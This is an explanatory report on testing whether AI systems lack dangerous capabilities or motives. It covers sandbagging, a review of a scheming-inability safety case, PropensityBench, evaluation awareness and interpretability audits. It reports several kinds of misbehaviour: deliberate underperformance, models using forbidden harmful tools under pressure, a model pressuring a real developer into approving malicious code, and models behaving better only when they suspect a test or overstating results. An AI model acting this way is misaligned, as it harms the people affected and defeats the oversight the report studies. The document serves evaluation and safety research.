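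Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model to make the demonstrated behaviour more likely. A single example is too little to teach a model graduate-level science, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had most of the ability. If the training and test problems come from the same pool, a model could only keep deliberately underperforming by solving the training problems and failing the test problems, with nothing in the problems themselves to show which set they belong to.

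Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and the blue team continued to suspect it. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. This is a much smaller problem for excluding a capability than for catching sandbaggers, because a capability exclusion concerns what the system can do after good training, whatever held it back before. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

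### Where fine-tuning falls short

Training on one task may not restore performance on another. Oak underperformed on only one test, and training it on the others did not improve its score on that one. Testers therefore need correct demonstrations of the specific task they are worried about. For open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can supply them.

The demonstrations also have to suit the model. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If all the demonstrations use exact mathematics, fine-tuning will steer the model away from that method, and its score will understate its ability. Demonstrations from a weaker source can also teach a model to perform below its ability.

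*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, an ICML 2026 paper, offers a partial solution to the shortage of good demonstrations. The researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover its performance using only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its demonstrations restored nearly all of the performance. When it was much weaker, fine-tuning disrupted the sandbagging enough for subsequent reinforcement learning to recover the remaining performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead.

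This worked only when the model couldn't distinguish training from later use, since a model that could might perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's news report on the study, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, notes that the tasks were short and single-step, and that sandbagging instilled by narrow training may be more superficial than sandbagging a model learns on its own. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their password-locked models.

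Longer tasks may make it easier for a model to notice that its situation no longer matches the training examples, because after a few steps it is continuing its own work rather than the demonstrator's. Balesni and colleagues list the ability to recognise one's own text as a possible early sign that a model could exploit this mismatch.

Testers can also look for sandbagging by comparing a series of models of increasing general ability. If dangerous-capability scores rise steadily through the series and then drop at the newest model, the drop needs explaining. This check relies on abilities growing predictably, but some appear suddenly. It also requires models that differ only in size and the amount of computing they use.

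### What sixty failures can show

Once testers have chosen the tasks and set the system up to perform as well as it can, they run the tests. Often the system fails every attempt. How strongly this suggests that it lacks the capability depends partly on the number of attempts.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 60 in a row fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This is about 4.6 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. Testers who see 60 failures in a row can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 5 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so it takes about 300 failures to bring it down to 1 per cent.

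Sixty attempts may provide much less evidence than sixty independent ones would. If the testers run each of twelve tasks five times, and a system that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, they learn little more than they would from twelve attempts. Twelve failures put the limit at about 22 per cent.

Even a true rate far below 5 per cent can be dangerous if the system gets enough attempts. A system that succeeds once in a thousand tries would fail all 60 test attempts about 94 per cent of the time. If attackers then ran it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one success would be over 99 per cent. This matters most when attackers can fail repeatedly with little consequence, as when they search for flaws in a downloaded program. It matters less when the first mistake sets off an alarm, because the attacker may get only one chance.

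Extra attempts also can't compensate for tasks that don't represent the real activity well. Suppose testers think a system is as likely as not to be able to break into bank networks, and see a 20 per cent chance that their tasks are so unrepresentative that even a capable system would fail every time. If the tasks are good, a capable system would succeed in one attempt out of ten, so it would almost never fail 60 times in a row. After 60 failures, the chance that the system is capable falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. After 6,000 failures it is still about 17 per cent, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the tasks, and only better tasks would reduce it.

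Finally, testers combine the results for the separate abilities. If the bank theft has four steps and the system manages each one half the time, its chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, assuming that the steps are independent and the system gets one try at each. With three tries at each step, it would complete any given step 87.5 per cent of the time and all four about 59 per cent of the time. Testers can check their assumptions by running the whole chain and comparing the system's success rate with the one they calculated. If it never succeeds, they can break the tasks into smaller pieces to estimate how far it is from success.

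### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case based on this kind of evidence. The lab argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

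DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth (acting without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. On this argument, a model that lacks either ability could not cause such harm. DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them, and cites the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

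Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, but only limited contact with DeepMind. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid all settling on the same concerns. They then checked the logic of every step, looked for other routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of developers who assess their own work.

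The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

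The broad claims had weak support, largely because the tests covered so little. Nine of the eleven awareness tests followed one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Even if these were a random sample of the situations that call for awareness, failing all three would rule out only success rates above about 63 per cent. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests especially informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. A third test measured persuasion more than stealth, and the models did fairly well on it, swaying people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

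The tests also mainly examined the language model on its own. The reviewers wrote their own description of how a company might deploy such a model and counted eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Memory could let the model build up awareness over many sessions, but each test lasted only one. An employee might also paste details of the company's systems into a prompt, leaving the model less to work out for itself.

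### Does severe harm need exceptional stealth?

The reviewers most directly challenged the premise that an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for this premise in its diagram of the argument, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

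They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past the ordinary checks and into a powerful system without exceptional stealth.

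CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which included financial losses above $1 billion. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a system that deliberately works against its developers. Such a system would need some stealth to make a harmful change look innocent. But if one bad change can pass ordinary review by accident, a saboteur may need only moderate skill to get a similar one through. A model could then fall well short of the most skilled humans, as DeepMind's tests suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and still be stealthy enough to cause severe harm.

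DeepMind acknowledged several weaknesses in the comparison with employees. AI systems may act faster than people can follow and have more opportunities to do harm. They may also produce more code than anyone can review carefully, and companies may have financial reasons to watch them less closely. Each weakness would reduce how much stealth a system needs.

### The circularity in testing for awareness

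A model with some situational awareness might recognise a test of that awareness, see that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions, and fail on purpose. Testers would therefore expect failure both from a model that lacks awareness and from one that has enough to hide it. The reviewers objected that DeepMind's case assumes the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the case is meant to show. Balesni and colleagues had identified the same problem. Testers can often rule out sandbagging by showing that a system is incapable of it, but not when the ability under test is one that sandbagging requires.

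An aware model could also fail the stealth tests on purpose, which weakens the advantage of needing only one of the two inabilities. Suppose the evidence for each inability had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the evidence for both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If the same sandbagging caused half of the errors in each, both would be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time.

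Testers can avoid this circularity only with evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. They could fine-tune the model on correct examples, read its written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, or compare its scores with the trend from smaller models that probably can't sandbag. The reviewers found that DeepMind had used no technique to rule out sandbagging. This leaves a gap in the argument, but it is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues thought that models of the time probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without being specifically trained to, though they would not give strong assurances.

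The reviewers also doubted that behavioural tests alone, however many, could be enough. Engineers of safety-critical systems typically have to show that the probability of a severe failure is around one in a billion. By the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts, a tester would have to see a model fail about three billion independent attempts, with no successes, to reach that figure. Other industries also support such claims with evidence such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on the company's development process. Few AI developers could meet this standard. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research.

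The reviewers also praised much of DeepMind's work. DeepMind clearly claimed that its model lacked the dangerous capability, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's goals were good. It set out its argument step by step, designed thoughtful tests and released them for others to use. It was also unusually open about how much the argument depended on those tests and about what might defeat it, including sandbagging. The reviewers regarded the gaps they found as typical of the field, and they could find them in such detail only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

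### How success and effort make the claim testable

A single success refutes the claim that a system can't do something, such as steal the records from a realistic copy of the bank's network without help. Refuting a claim with a numerical threshold takes slightly more evidence. If a developer says that a system succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts, three successes in 60 would be strong evidence against the claim, since a system with a 1 per cent success rate would have only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times. Because DeepMind released its tests, outsiders can also look for a success that its own staff missed.

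The harder testers try to get a system to perform a dangerous task, the more convincing its failure is as evidence that it lacks the capability. Testers can give the system better tools, train it on correct answers and bring in outside specialists. Each addition that makes no difference removes one possible explanation for the low score. If the score stops rising after 100 hours of work and stays flat for another 400, an attacker with a similar budget is unlikely to do much better using the same methods, though someone with a newer method might, even after the system's release.

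## Testing that a system lacks a dangerous motivation

If a system steals a bank's records when asked, a tester learns only that it is able to steal them and that it follows such requests. To find out whether it would steal them unasked, the tester has to give it an opportunity to do so and leave the choice to the system.

### From a motive to a test

The tester first names an act that would reveal the motive and has few innocent explanations. Suppose a developer claims that its office assistant, an AI system that handles a company's email and files, has no goal of staying in operation. One revealing act would be for the assistant to copy its own program to an outside server after reading that the company plans to replace it. If the assistant's duties included making backups, the copy would reveal little.

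The tester then supplies the means to act on the motivation. An assistant that doesn't copy itself may want to survive but not know how, so the tester gives it a real or simulated copying command and explains what it does. In a separate run, the tester can tell the assistant to use the command, to confirm that it can.

The assistant also needs a harmless way to achieve the same goal. Suppose it is told to keep customers' order records available after the replacement. If the only way to do this is to copy everything, including itself, an assistant that does so may just be following instructions. But if it has an approved archive for the records and still copies itself, the task no longer explains that choice.

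Next, the tester varies the pressure and the wording. A system that behaves well under ordinary conditions may behave differently an hour before a deadline, or after being told that nobody reads the logs. Wording matters because a system may have learned to avoid commands with alarming names without considering what the commands do.

Finally, the tester repeats all this in many different contexts, because repeating one scenario reveals little about others. If an unwanted tendency appears in one in every 200 kinds of situation, and the tester tries 50 kinds chosen at random, the tester will miss it about 78 per cent of the time, however often each one is repeated.

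### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applies most of this procedure on a large scale. It covers cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources and dominating other agents. Language models wrote the scenarios and 54 human reviewers checked them. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, giving 5,874 tasks.

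In each task, the model under test plays a workplace role and has a job to finish, such as getting access to a computer's logs. It has simulated tools, including some for gathering information, a safe one that should finish the job, and a harmful one that will. The model is told that either the safe or the harmful tool would finish the job, that the harmful one is forbidden, and what damage it would do. The harmful tool gives the model the means to do harm even if it could never do so unaided.

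The safe tool always returns an error message that attributes the fault to another part of the system, so that the model doesn't spend time trying to fix its request. If the model resists using the harmful tool or gives up, it receives a message that increases the pressure. Each of the twelve messages is stronger than the last, and the senders rise in rank from automated systems to senior executives and board members. The model has up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve more after each one, for a maximum of 156. The run ends early if the model uses the harmful tool.

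Five of the six kinds of pressure are a shortage of time, financial losses, a shortage of resources such as memory, an offer of more influence, and a threat to the model's own operation. The sixth is a statement that fewer people are checking what the model does. Sehwag and colleagues call this "evaluation awareness", a term that usually refers to a model recognising that it is being tested.

A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four domains. The table gives the scores of seven of the twelve models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. The last column shows scores when the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name.

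| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure, tool renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

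o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look almost equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the harmful tool about seven times as often as o3. A developer who tested the models only without pressure would have missed this difference.

Models also differed in how much pressure they withstood. In runs where they eventually used the harmful tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at an average pressure level of 1.1 out of 12, and GPT-4o at 5.8. GPT-4o also declared most often that it could not finish the job safely, doing so at about half of the pressure levels. General ability correlated only weakly with the scores, at about 0.10.

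Renaming the tool affected o4-mini most. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, while the tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. Across the benchmark, such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, so much of its restraint had depended on the alarming names. An exclusion based on the first score alone would have failed once a customer gave a dangerous tool a bland name.

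The models understood the rules. When the researchers asked them directly, they answered in more than 99 per cent of scenarios that the harmful tool was forbidden.

It is harder to tell what the models wanted. The safe tool never works, so a model can finish the job only by breaking the rule. The scores therefore measure how readily a model breaks a rule to finish its work, which is a dangerous tendency but different from a wish to spread or gain power. The models' own explanations mostly cited the need to complete the task, and all six kinds of pressure raised the scores, as one would expect if the models were trying to finish their work. A test for a wish for power would provide a safe tool that works and check whether the model still chose the harmful one.

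PropensityBench is still well suited to refuting a claim that a model "does not take forbidden shortcuts under pressure". If the developer had set the threshold at 1 in 1,000 runs, even o3 would have exceeded it about a hundredfold. This is partly because a run of up to 156 turns counts as a failure if the model takes even one forbidden shortcut, but an agent working for a year would take far more turns than that.

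### Measuring a tendency on a scale

A model's PropensityBench score depends partly on which scenarios are used. Examiners have a similar problem when one year's exam is harder than the last. They deal with it using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions separately from the ability of the candidates. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extended this method from abilities to tendencies.

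For an ability, the usual formula for the chance of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the candidate's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. That chance always rises with ability, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty.

With a tendency, a system can have too much or too little. Suppose it has to choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A slightly overcautious system takes the certain $10, and a very reckless one gambles on the $500. Success requires a level of caution inside a band, from a lower limit *b*ₗ to an upper limit *b*ᵤ. The formula multiplies two curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

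P = σ(a′(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(a′(*b*ᵤ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

In this formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, *r* is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain in the middle of the band, however narrow it is. Replacing *a* with a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to one half at the edges.

For a band from −3 to 1 with *a* = 1, *r* is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. A system at −1, the middle of the band, is certain to succeed. The probability of success is about 0.54 for a system at the upper edge and about 0.17 for a system at 2, one unit above the band.

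To measure a system, the researchers give it many questions with different bands and find the value of θ that best fits its right and wrong answers. They tried this with four traits: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Each trait had about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 judged each question's band using a written scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then instructed twelve models to show each trait at seven strengths. For most combinations of model and trait, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was 0.9 or more.

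This shows that the method can detect a tendency that someone has added. But if a short instruction can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, measuring it without instructions is weak evidence of how it will behave once a customer adds some. A claim that the model lacks a dangerous motivation would therefore have to state which instructions it covers.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether knowing a model's tendencies helps predict its performance on new tasks. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first from the abilities each question demanded and then from those abilities together with the bands. They scored the program by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage supplied, adding the bands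 for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score by just under 0.02, from a baseline between 0.67 and 0.69. On six existing benchmarks not designed around these traits, adding the bands for three of the traits raised the score by 0.019 when the program had not trained on questions from the benchmark it was predicting. The score rose for ten of the twelve models, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. When the program had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

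These improvements are real but small, and they concern correct answers rather than dangerous acts. Ambition is not one of the four traits, though the formula could in principle handle it. When a motive can never be too weak, the formula needs no lower limit and becomes the ability formula in reverse. But someone would first have to write a scale for ambition and questions to go with it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes some way towards this with scales and questions for 28 traits, released in October. The traits closest to ambition are the need for power, defined as a tendency to seek personal impact or control, and power as a value, which means treating status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. The battery also covers the need for achievement and temporal discounting. Measuring temporal discounting would help to distinguish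 a system that gives the future little weight from one that can't plan for it.

So far, nobody has used the battery to report how much any AI system wants power. Romero and colleagues checked only their materials. One language model wrote each question to fit an intended band, and another judged which band it fit without seeing the intended one. The two agreed exactly on 30.5 per cent of questions and to within one level at both ends of the band on 83.2 per cent. Because both models used the same written scales, their agreement shows that the questions are consistent with those scales. It doesn't show whether a system that scores high on the need for power would be more likely to seize control of anything.

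### Answers and actions

The battery's questions describe a situation and ask the system to pick one of three options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are poor evidence of what an AI agent will do. An agent is a language model plus software that feeds it information, turns its output into actions and often gives it a memory. Anyone who judges an agent by questionnaire assumes that the agent will behave as the bare model's answers suggest, and that its behaviour in a few situations is representative of its behaviour in the rest.

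They illustrate the first assumption with a model that is about to be retired. The questionnaire version tells the model that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see office chatter about lunch, a fire safety policy, some files, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Without being prompted, it would have to notice that the email concerned itself, work out that copying was possible, and think of doing it. The agent also acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions, while the questionnaire ends with one answer.

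For its answers to be accurate, the model would also have to predict how it would behave as an agent and report that prediction honestly. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they trust a questionnaire about extraversion only if high scorers are outgoing in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that only experiments can show how far a model's answers diverge from its actions.

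An incident in July 2026 suggests that a model's answers and its actions can differ widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a questionnaire would have recorded the right answer despite the behaviour. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern.

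PropensityBench avoids part of this criticism because it scores what a model does with its tools over many turns. But it presents a simplified workplace in which the prompt identifies the harmful option and explains the harm, so it can't show whether an agent would look for such an option on its own.

### Good behaviour under test

A system that behaves well in every test may lack the dangerous motive, may have it and be waiting for a better moment, or may have one that only certain situations trigger. All three would produce the same test record. This is the main objection to behavioural evidence, and more realistic tests would not remove it. Cohen and colleagues base their proposal to ban certain long-term planning agents on this objection.

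To wait until real use before acting on a dangerous motivation, a system needs some way to tell real use from a test. In the tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A system that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. An honest cashier may know that the manager sometimes plants a banknote on the floor and still hand in every note. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Excluding a dangerous motivation requires invariance, which a system can have even if it often recognises tests.

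One way to measure invariance is to run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, using a "honeypot", a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent.

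This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. But another of peralice's observations supports the same conclusion. Over a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming benchmark with an accidental flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5. A developer relying on the honeypots alone would have concluded that the tendency to cheat had nearly gone.

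If a system suspects a test both with and without a cue, its behaviour can stay the same across the two runs even if it would act differently when it didn't suspect one. Testers therefore also need to know what the system believed in each run. Anthropic has tried to estimate this from its models' internal activity, and cheema reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

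The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. Only the first explanation would support concluding that the newer models lack a dangerous motivation.

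A system that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model believed that nobody would get hurt. A system that readily persuades itself that its victims are imaginary can also do so outside a test. Bad behaviour in a suspected test is therefore much more informative than good behaviour.

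Tests can also miss a dangerous motive because nothing in them triggers it, even if the system isn't deceiving anyone. An agent that runs a shop honestly for months might begin hiding losses from the owner the first time the business is close to bankruptcy, even if it never planned to and had no earlier inclination to lie. Making the tests look more realistic would not reveal this tendency unless one of them included a failing shop.

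### Planting hidden goals to check the auditors

Testers can at least measure how well they detect motives that a system conceals. Developers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then check whether auditors who haven't been told the goal can find it.

How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how often the auditors find hidden goals and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that the auditors have found nine out of ten planted goals and raised a false alarm on one in ten models that had no hidden goal. If they find nothing in the new model, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls to about 3 per cent. Goals that arise by themselves may be harder to find. If the auditors would catch only three in ten of those, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent.

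Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Like planted sandbagging, a planted goal may be more superficial than one a model develops by itself. The planted goal also reflects what its designers thought a hidden goal would look like, and the auditors may share the designers' assumptions.

Planted faults can still expose weak auditors. Taylor and colleagues ran a sandbagging contest in which the auditors at first misjudged four of five models. Without the planted cases, nobody would have known that a clean verdict from that team would have been weak evidence.

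Better tools can make an audit more likely to find a dangerous motivation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used automated auditors to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Auditors with a tool for reading the model's internal activity did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model. This is useful because when a goal arises by accident, the training data may contain no documents that reveal it.

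### Evidence from inside the model

The tool works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model and train one to describe an activation in ordinary language and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the model was processing.

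In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Behavioural tests alone would have missed this, as would reading the model's written reasoning. The same method might reveal that a model was holding back or planning to.

But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so a description could mislead a human reader and still contain what the second copy needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods, and an auditor using the tool for a safety case would have to do the same.

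This kind of evidence has become more urgent because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies models' internal workings, used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a network produces its behaviour. In December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change by their team at Google DeepMind.

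A complete account would have given the most direct support for excluding a dangerous motivation, because an auditor could have searched it for that goal. Partial tools can give evidence that a motive is present, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the tool may have missed it. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already uses monitors based on them.

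These tools are also better suited to catching a system that is deliberately hiding a dangerous motivation than one whose dangerous motivation has not yet been triggered. When a system recognises a test and decides to behave well, that decision may leave traces in its activations. The shopkeeping agent that would hide losses only when close to bankruptcy may show no such traces while business is good. To look for that tendency, an auditor would still have to think of bankruptcy as a possible trigger and put the agent in that situation.

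## How quickly each exclusion stops holding

An exclusion that is true and well supported when a developer publishes it can stop holding a few months later, in one of two ways. In *claim erosion*, the claim becomes false, as when a system that couldn't break into a bank's network gets better tools and can. In *evidence erosion*, the old tests can no longer distinguish a true claim from a false one. A system that has learned to recognise the tests, for example, might pass them whether or not it had a dangerous goal.

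A developer has to withdraw a claim that has become false and protect people in some other way, but if only the evidence has weakened, the claim may still be true and the developer can try to support it with new tests.

Capability exclusions tend to become false as systems improve, and the rate of improvement gives a rough idea of when. The evidence for a motivation exclusion tends to stop being valid before the exclusion itself becomes false. When that happens, the cause is usually an event such as retraining, which can't be predicted from a growth rate.

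### How fast systems are learning to do longer tasks

The best-known measure of this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people. The agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works.

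The measure suits claims about long-horizon planning because METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. This excludes a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, but not a task such as repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes another fault.

In early 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. That month Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

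In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, where Cotra had put the top fifth of the possibilities.

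### Estimating an expiry date

If this growth continues, a developer can estimate when a capability exclusion will become false. Let H be the length of task that systems can do now, H* the length that the claim rules out, and D the doubling time. After t months, the length has grown to H × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives

time left = D × log₂(H* / H).

Suppose an attack would take a skilled person two months, or about 320 working hours. Systems can now do 40-hour tasks, so they are three doublings short of that. At 3.6 months per doubling, the claim that they can't carry out the attack will hold for about another 10.8 months.

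The table gives the months left for each of three thresholds. Its doubling times are the latest estimate, the four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot, and the older average of seven months.

| Task the system must be unable to do | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
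|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (80 hours) | 3.6 | 4 | 7 |
| Two months (320 hours) | 10.8 | 12 | 21 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20.3 | 22.6 | 39.5 |

Raising the threshold adds less time than one might expect. Moving it from a two-week task to a one-year task makes it 25 times as long, but at the fastest rate the claim holds for only about 17 months longer.

The trend compares successive models, so the formula estimates when the newest systems will cross a threshold. A finished model does not improve by itself, so a claim about its capabilities becomes false only when someone gives the model better tools or prompts, or trains it further.

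The table also assumes that a system becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time. Many claims set a limit below 50 per cent, like the earlier example in which model M had to complete fewer than 10 per cent of two-week software projects. On METR's logistic curve, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-week task and an 80 per cent chance of finishing a task one-fifth as long. It would then have a 35 per cent chance on a two-week task and a 14 per cent chance on a two-month task, and its chance would fall to 10 per cent only on tasks of about 13 weeks. Such a system would already refute the claim about M, although the table has a two-week threshold holding for at least 3.6 months.

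### How far to trust the estimate

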